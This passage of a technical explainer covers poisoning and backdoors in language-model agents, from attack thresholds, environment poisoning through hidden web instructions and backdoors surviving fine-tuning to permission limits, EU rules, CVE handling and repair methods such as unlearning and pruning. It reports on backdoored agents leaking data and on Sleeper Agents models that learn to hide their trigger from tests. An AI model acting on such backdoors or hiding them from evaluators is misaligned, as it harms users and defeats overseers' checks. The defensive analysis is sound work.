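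Whether the attack works depends heavily on how many examples the attacker can plant. In the retail experiment, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect. With 80, the attack worked on 1% of tasks, and with 100 it worked on 97%. If a similar threshold applied to the coding agent, a limit of ten examples per project would force the attacker to prepare about ten convincing projects. The web-browsing agent needed 225 poisoned examples for any effect at all, so the company shouldn't treat 100 as a fixed threshold.

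The teacher gives outsiders another way in. It may read web pages or tool output while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions there. If the teacher obeys them, its malicious action becomes a training example, although the attacker never had access to the training set. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. They tested whether the fine-tuned agents would obey the same hidden instructions:

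| Agent | Poisoned share of training data | Obeyed before fine-tuning | Obeyed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

Some of this increase may come from the agents becoming more capable. Before fine-tuning, the web agent completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks. An agent fine-tuned on clean examples would have been a better comparison.

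The company also inherits whatever is in the downloaded model, and its own clean fine-tuning may not remove it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked on more than 90% of airline tasks and on every web task. They had planted it by poisoning 50% and 25% of the training data, which a dishonest publisher could easily do but an outsider couldn't. In a separate test on a retail agent with 5% poison, reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised ordinary task success from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which the agent could do while leaking data.

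Tracing the model's ancestry can show which publishers the company relies on. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that hashes the files involved in a training run and signs a record of them. The signed record can reveal later tampering, but the system doesn't yet check whether the original data was poisoned.

The next step is to work out how an attacker would use each opportunity. If the agent handles reports from the public, the attacker can plant a trigger through old bug reports and activate it by including it in a new one. If the agent works only on private code, the attacker needs a trigger that employees will supply, such as the name of a popular library. An attacker who makes the agent write insecure code in general needs no trigger, so keeping outsiders away from the finished agent wouldn't prevent the attack.

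| Entry point | Access needed | Persistence | Possible exploit | Check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug reports and fixes | An account, plus a project to control the fix | Until the company retrains without them, starting from a clean model | A new report containing the trigger | Limit examples per project; save and hash each copy | Several fake projects or a stolen maintainer account |
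| Pages and tools the teacher reads | Control of one page or tool | The same | Similar text in front of the finished agent | Run the teacher offline; record what it reads | Instructions inside the bug reports |
| Downloaded model | The publisher's account, or a convincing copy | Can survive clean fine-tuning | A trigger the publisher knows | Verify the signature; fix the version | A genuine signature on a poisoned model |
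| Training code and settings | An employee's login or a compromised library | Every model trained with them | A planted trigger or a general weakness | Second reviewer; fixed library versions | A dishonest insider or a missed change |
| Quantised model on the server | Access to storage or the conversion tool | Until someone replaces it | A backdoor absent from the original | Test and hash the converted file | A rare trigger; bit flips in memory |
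| New reports during use | An account | One task, unless the agent saves the text | Prompt injection, with no poisoning | Restrict the agent's tools | Bad code that passes review |

Most of these checks limit who can contribute, because checking the content itself works poorly. Boisvert and colleagues ran four models designed to detect unsafe text over the directly poisoned data, and none flagged more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean retail examples, largely because they contained addresses and card numbers.

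One of the four did better on the web examples from environment poisoning, which contained visible instructions. It caught 69% of them with no false alarms, but would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in place. A method that inspected the finished models caught every triggered task, but it flagged at least 97% of harmless ones.

### Limiting the damage from a backdoor nobody finds

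A developer who can't rule out a backdoor can still control what it would be able to do. A simple estimate of the expected loss is:

expected loss = P(trigger arrives) × P(agent obeys it) × damage its permissions allow

Finding and removing a backdoor lowers the second term. Restricting permissions lowers the third, and works just as well if nobody discovers the backdoor.

Suppose the agent holds a password for all 40 of the company's code repositories. One successful trigger could expose all of them. If the agent instead gets a temporary credential for only the repository it is working on, the same trigger could expose only that one. The backdoor is just as likely to work, but if the repositories are equally valuable, the possible damage per incident falls by a factor of 40.

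| Permission | What a triggered agent could do | Narrower permission | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Send code and passwords to the attacker | Access only to an internal copy of approved packages | The agent hides data in a change that becomes public |
| Direct changes to released software | Ship a security flaw | A person approves each change | The reviewer misses a subtle flaw |
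| Passwords for every repository | Copy or damage all of them | A temporary credential for one | Damage to that one |
| Control over backups | Delete the code and its backups | A separate account manages backups | Recovery takes time |

These limits have to be enforced outside the model, in software that the agent can't alter. A backdoored model can ignore an instruction not to use the internet, but a network rule blocks the connection whatever the model outputs.

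The restrictions must also cover more than one kind of harm. Boisvert and colleagues note that an agent without outbound network access could still delete data, change permissions or email private information through an approved service. Actions that fit the task are the hardest to notice. When they trained a web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which an operator would probably notice quickly.

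*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also argues for analysing the agent and its surrounding software together. A model running on an isolated local machine can't send data out by itself, even if its weights contain a backdoor. The paper emphasises recovery, because an agent that can alter backups may also destroy the means of repairing its damage. In the paper's full scenario, a dormant instruction spreads across many agents until a later message triggers widespread destruction. The paper found no public record of such an attack up to 5 August 2026.

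Tighter permissions make the agent less useful. Without internet access it can't look up current documentation. Human approval takes staff time and becomes a weak check if one person has to review hundreds of changes a day. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, even security specialists accepted insecure code from a poisoned assistant. The company would do better to reserve careful review for changes to passwords, encryption, network access and the release process.

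### Which attackers are worth planning for

A list of possible attacks can grow without end, so the company needs a way to set priorities. Spring and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "threat model". In much academic work it is a mathematical declaration of what the attacker can do, while in operational security it comes from investigating what attackers can do in practice or have already done.

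Researchers often declare limits on what an attacker can do because this makes a problem easier to analyse. A common limit is how far the attacker can change each pixel of an image. A real attacker who can upload a picture can usually upload any picture, so this limit is unrealistic unless something enforces it, such as a person who would reject a distorted image. Declared limits still let researchers compare attacks and prove guarantees, but researchers can't tell from them which attack is likely.

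*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared academic assumptions with answers from 271 people who worked with AI. Most of the poisoning papers it considered let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents took a share in that range from public sources, and most used either no public data or a large amount.

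In the survey, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said the data was public. But about 42% of the respondents who kept their training data closed had taken at least some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have changed it before it was collected. Across the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else, as the company in the example does. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents partly through personal contacts and social media in 2023, so the figures may not represent the industry today.

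Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) criticise academic threat models more sharply in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, arguing that attackers choose simple, low-effort methods over the sophisticated calculations in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that involved gradient calculations or adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and they found decades-old tricks among the rest.

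Their argument also covered the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so query counts alone left out the value of people's time. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacking or defending machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars.

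This evidence is mostly about evasion. It is a weaker argument against poisoning, because many poisoning attacks need no gradients either. Buying expired domains and planting a phrase in a few hundred documents are simple and cheap. Spammers have already tried to skew Gmail's filter with misleading reports. A company that takes the argument seriously would worry less about imperceptible changes to images and more about crude poisoning of pages that anyone can edit.

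The shortage of recorded incidents is also harder to interpret for poisoning, because a backdoor may never be discovered, while someone can still examine a phishing page after it gets past a filter. That doesn't prove that hidden attacks are common. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers, and nobody has shown the opposite for poisoning.

Attackers' access to gradients also varies between systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers have no access to the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector. Anyone can compute gradients on the open model behind the coding agent, even if the company keeps its fine-tuned version private.

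For the coding agent, fake projects and malicious downloads therefore deserve attention first. Attacks that need an insider or precise control of computer memory are a lower priority, unless the agent's permissions would make even one successful attack disastrous.

### Aids to the analysis

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, provide a way to describe an attacker in more detail than "white-box" or "black-box" allows. The acronym stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Here is how it applies to someone who poisons the bug reports:

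| Part | Question | Attacker in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which properties of the input do they know the model uses? | The report's text, but perhaps not the company's hidden metadata |
| Algorithm | What do they know about the model and its training? | The public base model, but not the fine-tuning settings |
| Instances | Which training examples do they have? | Most of the same public reports |
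| Leverage | Which features can they change? | Their own reports, and fixes in projects they control |

The questions help expose assumptions a study leaves unstated. Suciu and colleagues found that one well-known evasion paper specified what the attacker knew about the model's parameters but not what they knew about its features. They also designed StingRay, a poisoning attack for attackers with limited knowledge and no control over labels. To get a malicious phone app past a detector, StingRay adds some of the app's features to harmless apps, which should still receive a "benign" label. If the developer trains the detector on enough of these altered apps, it learns to accept the malicious one.

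FAIL doesn't describe when an attack happens or how many accounts the attacker has. *WAPP* uses FAIL to describe the attacker's knowledge and adds separate categories for timing, volume, goals, skill and adaptation. FAIL also provides little detail on direct changes to parameters or on an agent's permissions.

The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems organised by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. It lists poisoned data and manipulated models under persistence, meaning ways to keep access after the victim restarts machines or changes passwords. This classification is a useful warning for incident responders, who might otherwise remove an intruder's account but leave the poisoned model running.

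In MITRE's ATLAS, the entry *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or labels, whether made through a supplier or after a break-in. Another entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers attackers releasing a new dataset or an altered version of an existing one. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) consider ATLAS better suited to operational use than general guidance is, because security teams can feed its entries into their existing threat-tracking tools.

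An entry in ATLAS doesn't show how common an attack is. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that reproduces the catalogue, shows a maturity label of "realized" for training-data poisoning, but ATLAS's case studies include the chatbot Tay, which may not have been poisoned. Anyone using the catalogue to set priorities should read the cases behind a label.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, includes "Data and Model Poisoning" as entry LLM04 in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. The entry covers pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data, and its advice includes tracking data sources, checking suppliers, versioning datasets and testing for unusual behaviour. It is a convenient checklist for an application team, but embedding data can mean documents that a system searches while answering. These are much easier to clean up than trained parameters,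 so the company should record the two separately.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives the most practical help with data handling. It recommends provenance records, hashes, digital signatures, access controls and encryption, and it discusses the expired-domain attack and maliciously timed Wikipedia edits. It also calls for suppliers of pretrained models to provide assurances about their training data. These measures don't detect poison that was in the data from the start.

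The company in the example could use FAIL to describe an attacker, ATLAS to look for attacks missing from its threat model, the OWASP entry to question the application team and the CISA guidance to secure the data pipeline. None of them covers the damage this particular agent could do with its passwords and tools, so the company has to work that out itself.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be protected against poisoning. These include certain systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as safety components in some regulated products. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance.

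Paragraph 5 requires a provider's technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for manipulation of pretrained components used in training, which clearly includes tampering with a base model. It is less clear whether the term covers altering the weights on a running server, but the general duty to resist outside interference would apply to that too.

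The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no maximum share of poisoned data and doesn't require any particular detector. Providers and regulators could therefore disagree about how much checking is enough. A written threat model would help a provider explain its choices, though it wouldn't prove them adequate.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups, even if its permissions let it do serious damage.

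## Reporting, scoring and repairing a poisoned model

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, a well-established system helps people name and fix it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives the flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788 for a bug in the Apache web server. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names the type of mistake, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. The supplier then releases a patch, and users of older versions know to install it.

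Security teams can easily overlook a flaw that has no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that scanning tools check each installed version against the list of CVEs, and that US government rules about patching "known" vulnerabilities usually refer to those with identifiers.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They first imagined assigning one to gradient descent, an algorithm, because attackers can fool classifiers trained with it. Nobody owns gradient descent or knows a secure way to use it, so a single identifier would cover every model trained that way and come with no patch. The CVE rules of the time seemed to call for an identifier, but several analysts at the CERT Coordination Center thought the problem was a type of weakness and belonged in CWE.

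They then imagined giving one to a trained model file, which has a version and a publisher and often stays in use for several years. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A backdoor is a better candidate than the T-shirt, because nearly every image model can be fooled by some pattern, while a planted trigger is specific to one model and its descendants.

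Suppose a small company publishes the weights of a language model. A researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model obey any instruction that follows it, even one that breaks the operator's rules. The phrase works in 95 of 100 attempts. By then, other people have published 400 fine-tuned or quantised versions of the model.

### From discovery to response

Vulnerability management has six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Spring and colleagues expected discovery to change least for machine learning, since academics already publish attacks on named models. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a report on the example model would need more than a crash log. It should give the file's hash, the exact prompts, the sampling settings and the success rate with and without the phrase.

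At intake, an analyst usually scores the flaw. In CVSS 3.1, the version Spring and colleagues used, the base score for a flaw that harms only the component containing it is:

score = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI + 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The analyst rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. AV, AC, PR and UI describe where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0, 0.22 or 0.56. When anyone can easily attack over a network, the first four terms contribute 3.9. A minor loss of integrity adds 1.4, for a score of 5.3. A slightly different formula gives higher scores when the attack spreads to other systems.

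| Where the example model runs | Assumed harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with no tools | Minor loss of integrity | 5.3 |
| Assistant that reads private files, for logged-in staff | Serious loss of confidentiality | 6.5 |
| Public coding agent with passwords for other systems | Serious loss of all three, spreading to other systems | 10.0 |

Under CVSS, the analyst scores the reasonable worst case, and so would probably give the model file a 10 even though many of its users face much less danger. Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent example 10 and expected most model files to score above 9. They suspected that CVSS itself was the problem, since it also fits medical devices and industrial equipment badly, and preferred a scheme in which each organisation sets priorities for its own situation.

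Analysis is the search for the cause, which here may be a few hundred documents in a corpus that the company no longer has. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable component or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. Blocking the phrase at the input would be a mitigation, and it would fail if a slightly different phrase also worked.

To coordinate a response, the researcher has to notify the company, the makers of 400 other models and everyone who has built one of these models into a product. No complete list of those products exists, and many organisations don't record models as assets.

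Disclosure is harder still. Security researchers normally give a supplier time to prepare a patch before they publish, while machine-learning researchers often publish attacks without warning anyone. Neither custom works well for the example model, because a patch might never come and publishing the phrase would give a working attack to anyone who reads it. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) raised this problem, and also worried that companies without clear disclosure norms may prefer not to look for flaws in their models. The researcher could publish the file's hash and the type of harm, and give the phrase only to people who need it for testing. This would warn users, but it wouldn't stop the attacker who planted the phrase from using it.

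An operator responding to a poisoned model can find exact copies by their hash. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its hash, so a hash search would miss most of the 400 descendants.

### Whether a model should get a CVE

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA's security team argues that a model usually shouldn't receive a CVE. The team compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, the visitor may be able to steal data, but the fault is in the website, since the database is working as designed. In the same way, an application that lets strangers send unlimited queries to a model is responsible for what they extract. If a pickle file runs malicious code, the flaw is in the format or the loading software.

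The team proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users fix it. For jailbreaks and membership inference, the team's answer is nearly always no, because models in general are vulnerable to such attacks and an identifier would add no further information.

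For the example model, the answer to both questions is yes, because the phrase overrides the operator's rules and an identifier would show users which file to stop using. NVIDIA accepts this exception for deliberately backdoored weights, though it says supply-chain checks are often a better remedy. But a check such as a signature wouldn't help if the file was backdoored before the company signed it, while an identifier would still warn users.

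The current rules also favour assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in AI systems, but they do not settle the matter. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from basing that decision solely on the type of technology, and list AI as an example. They also recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. If the supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, the other organisations should normally agree.

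Whether a backdoored model qualifies for an identifier then depends largely on how the backdoor got there. The rules exclude general-purpose malicious code, and that exclusion might cover a model that its publisher deliberately backdoored. They also exclude flaws planted for education or research, so a demonstration such as PoisonGPT might not qualify. Products that someone has modified to make them malicious, including by adding a backdoor, may qualify. The rules don't mention poisoned training data, where an honest company publishes the file it meant to, unaware of the backdoor. In doubtful cases, they recommend assigning an identifier.

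The descendants are the most awkward part. Products that share the vulnerable code must share one identifier, but if it is uncertain whether they do, each should normally get its own. Fine-tuned models have the same origin and architecture but not exactly the same parameters, so the example could get one identifier or 401, depending on whether an analyst counts inherited parameters as shared code. A single identifier would be far more useful because users need to know that the problems have a common source.

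The CVE Program set up an AI working group to clarify such questions. A survey it ran on when to assign identifiers produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes of the CVE Board. Its main publication is a blog post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities* (CVE Program, 2025), which went online on 18 February. According to a second-hand account by the security firm Zafran, the group's early thinking was that a prompt injection that merely gets past a filter generally wouldn't qualify for an identifier, but one that exposes personal data could.

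By October 2025 the group had also drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook focuses on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and the group believed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members were still discussing whether to issue it as a white paper or a blog post. Notes from a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) don't mention the playbook and instead cover the flood of reports from AI tools that look for bugs in ordinary software.

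CWE has no obvious entry for the example either. The April 2026 edition of CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four types: poor handling of adversarial inputs, unchecked output from generative models, unfiltered input to language-model prompts, and insecure settings for running a model. None describes a model that learned from poisoned data. The editors note that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Data poisoning", for example, is the attacker's action, while a CWE entry should describe the developer's mistake, such as training on files without checking their hashes.

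Companies can also set narrower rules. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes unsafe model behaviour such as jailbreaks and generally reserves identifiers for flaws in software that OpenAI distributes. A backdoor in a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers would therefore be unlikely to get one. This makes some sense because customers can't patch those servers, but they might still want to know that a model they relied on had been compromised.

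### What the existing records contain

CVE records about models were once very rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* found only one as of September 2022, for an attack that copied an email company's spam-filtering model to get around it. Spring and colleagues had pointed to another possible case, a flaw in Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category and another criticised the choice. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, related to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software around models. The rest, about 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on AI that fit NIST's taxonomy, though some of its categories contained very few records.

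Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in the whole period. The gap is too large to come from a few missing months, so the two counts must use different definitions of "AI-related". Neither count shows how common poisoned models are, because backdoors in models, unlike bugs in the programs that serve them, are not easy to report through the CVE system.

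### Reports and databases built for AI

Some researchers would rather build a new vulnerability database for AI. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes one with its own version of CWE and fields for the model's type and version, the type of weakness, the root cause, the impact and a severity score adapted to AI. For the example model, the root-cause field could record that the backdoor came from poisoned data, which would help anyone who had used the same dataset.

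*Position* (2024) argues that an independent organisation should monitor reports of AI security incidents and advise the people affected. It also lists problems that a new database wouldn't solve. Companies want to protect their data and models, somebody has to accept responsibility for each vulnerability, and nobody has settled which details other developers need in order to learn from a report.

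Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus more on the people who find flaws. They propose a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company the flaw may affect. They deliberately define "flaw" more broadly than "vulnerability", so a finder needn't prove that a problem meets the CVE definition before reporting it.

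All of these schemes depend on companies accepting reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, while many companies that build applications on other people's models used generic policies.

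| Proposal | Result for the example model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CVE for the training algorithm | One record covering countless models | Doesn't tell users which file to remove |
| CVE for the model file | A record naming the published weights | Unclear how to treat 400 descendants |
| CVEs only for applications and frameworks | A separate record for each vulnerable product, if any | Leaves out the shared cause |
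| NVIDIA's exception | A record for the deliberately backdoored file | The finder may not know whether anyone planted it |
| AI vulnerability database | A record with the model version and root cause | Security tools would have to start using a second database |
| AI flaw report | A warning to the company and other affected developers | Depends on finding those developers |

A CVE for the original file, linked to a fuller AI flaw report, looks like the best available choice. Existing tools could use the identifier, and the report could include the test prompts and a list of models derived from the file. NVIDIA's distinction between deliberate and accidental behaviour would be a poor basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE, because users face the same danger either way and the researcher usually cannot find out who wrote the poison.

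### Withdrawing, rolling back and retraining

The quickest response is for the company to withdraw the file and warn users, which stops new downloads but does nothing about existing copies. An operator can then roll back to an earlier model. This works well if the poison arrived in a recent fine-tuning run and the earlier version is clean.

Rolling back part of a pretraining run saves much less. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the corpus, the first is likely to appear about 0.4% (1/251) of the way through training, so the last clean checkpoint would preserve almost none of the work. A later checkpoint, saved before the backdoor began to work, would already have been trained on some of the poison.

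Researchers judge other repairs against retraining without the poison, but retraining only works if the developer finds enough of the poison. If an attacker planted 500 documents like those Souly and colleagues used and the developer removed half, 250 would remain. That was enough to backdoor every model size in their experiment, so the developer could pay for a new training run and end up with the same backdoor.

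In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied repair when the developer has identified only some of the manipulated examples in an image dataset. Most methods, including full retraining without the identified examples, worked only when most of the manipulated data had been identified. One method, which weakens the parameters most important to the identified examples, had some success when only a small part had been identified.

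*Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to find the poisoned training images using a single input that the backdoor affects. It estimates how much each training image contributed to the error, then transforms the images in ways that should break the link between poison and trigger. If an image's estimated contribution drops sharply, the image is probably poisoned. The method gave the best repairs in tests on three attacks and three image datasets, but applying it to a web-scale text corpus would be a much larger job.

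### Changing the existing model

Fine-tuning a poisoned model takes less compute than retraining it, but fine-tuning on clean examples alone often leaves the backdoor in place, as the agent experiments showed. If the developer knows the trigger phrase, they can train the model to ignore it by including it in training prompts and correcting the bad behaviour it brings out. The model may learn to ignore only that exact wording, however. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave well on prompts that had previously drawn out the bad behaviour. Some models became better at recognising the real trigger, so they passed more tests while keeping the backdoor.

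Pruning removes the parts of a network that appear to carry the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg ran clean inputs through image and speech networks and removed the least active units, since a unit that responds only to a trigger should be inactive on clean data. An attacker can get around this by making the backdoor use units that ordinary inputs also need, so Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the pruned network on clean data. In some cases, the combination cut the attack success rate to zero while reducing accuracy by 0.4%. Pruning is harder in language models because a rarely used unit may be needed for an uncommon fact or a minority language.

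Machine unlearning tries to give a model the parameters it would have had if it had never seen certain examples. Developers mostly want it for privacy, so that they can honour a request to delete someone's data without retraining. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the examples to be forgotten:

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples)

The earlier one-parameter model, y = θx, shows what can go wrong. Clean training gave θ = 1, and 10% poison moved it to 0. At θ = 0, the gradient on the poison is 9. A step size α of 0.1 moves θ to 0.9, close to the correct value, but a step size of 0.3 moves it to 2.7, further from the correct value than the poison had put it. The developer can't use the poisoned examples alone to tell where to stop, because their loss keeps rising as θ moves away. Practical methods therefore also train on clean data to limit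 changes to the rest of the model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the poisoned examples, so incomplete detection couldn't explain a failure. They tested image classifiers and language models, using some attacks that lowered general accuracy and others that caused particular errors. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects across these attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and offered little advantage over retraining.

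The team also devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training images, trained the model, applied an unlearning method, and measured whether the model's gradients still aligned with that noise. A model not trained on the noise would show no alignment on average. The test can reveal leftover influence even when the model's answers look normal, although that influence may not be enough for a usable attack.

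Later work found that repairs can be reversed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) took models whose backdoors had apparently been removed and fine-tuned them on a very small number of poisoned examples, and the backdoors quickly returned. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) studied language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain text. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision but 83% after compression to 4 bits per parameter. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that compression rounded them to the same values as before. The experiment didn't test backdoors, but compression could also undo a backdoor repair that changes the weights only slightly.

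Deleting training data can complete an attack. In *Hidden Poison* (2022), Di and colleagues added two sets of images to a training set, one that poisoned the model and one that cancelled the poison. The model behaved normally until the developer deleted the second set at the attacker's request. Perfect unlearning would make this attack work better, since it would produce exactly the poisoned model the attacker wanted.

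| Repair | What the developer needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Control of the download page | Every existing copy |
| Rollback | A saved version from before the poison | Poison that arrived earlier than anyone thought |
| Retraining | The data, the computing power and most of the poison identified | Poison that nobody found |
| Fine-tuning | Good examples, preferably with the trigger | The same behaviour under other wording |
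| Pruning | The weights and some clean data | A backdoor in units that the model needs |
| Unlearning | The poisoned examples and usually clean data too | Influence that returns after further changes |

The company should first withdraw the example model, then roll back to a clean version if one exists. If the poison dates from pretraining, the company has to choose between an expensive retraining run and a cheaper repair that it can't fully trust. It could reasonably accept the repair for a chatbot with no tools, but not for an agent with passwords.

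### Evidence that a repair worked

Developers can best judge a repair by comparing the repaired model with one trained without the poisoned data. The repair passes a basic test if the trigger phrase sets off the planted behavior no more often in the repaired model than in the clean one, and the repaired model performs as well on ordinary tasks. Developers rarely have a clean model that is otherwise identical, but training two smaller models, one with the known poison and one without, can show whether the repair method works at all.

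If the phrase fails in all of n independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n, so 100 failures rule out rates above roughly 3%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. The attempts should cover many different requests, because the rare-string backdoor in the command-line agents worked repeatedly on a few requests and never on most others.

The tests should also include paraphrases of the trigger phrase, its use in other languages and its appearance in documents the model reads. The developer should repeat the tests on quantised copies and after some ordinary fine-tuning, since users will do both. A stricter check is to fine-tune the repaired model and a clean one on the same few poisoned examples. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, the repair has probably hidden the behaviour more than removed it.

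All this applies to the phrase the researcher found, but the same poisoned data could have planted another. A developer who doesn't know where the first came from can't rule that out. Identifying the poisoned documents is therefore valuable in itself, because they show what else the attacker tried to teach the model.

### Finding the descendants

Repairing a base model doesn't repair the models that people have already built from it. Someone has to find those models, and then each developer has to repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired base, or apply some other repair and test the result.

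A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a company can search for a vulnerable library. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI as well. They can record a model's datasets and its ancestors. With complete records, tracing the example would be simple:

1. Start from the hash of the poisoned file.
2. List every model that names that file as a parent.
3. Repeat the search for each of those models until no new ones appear.
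4. Test each model with the phrase, at the precision people use.
5. Find the products that contain the affected models and warn their owners.

If the poison came from a shared dataset, the search should start from the dataset's hash and include every model trained on it. It also has to cover merged models, which have several parents. A descendant isn't necessarily vulnerable, because its own training may have weakened the backdoor. A CVE record can list a descendant's status as "unknown", but the CVE Program's rules recommend changing this to "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time.

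The records are far from complete. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's base and state whether they fine-tuned, merged or quantised it, but relies on them to be accurate. Signed training records, such as AIBoMGen's, are harder to falsify but exist only for models trained inside a system that creates them.

Comparing models' weights can reveal some relationships that their documentation omits. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so closely related models remain measurably similar. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz et al., 2024) used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models without relying on their documentation. An investigator could use this method to find unlabelled descendants of the example model if the descendants' weights are public. It wouldn't find a model trained on the example model's answers, because a distilled model can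 have entirely different weights. Finding that connection would require a record of which model produced the training data.
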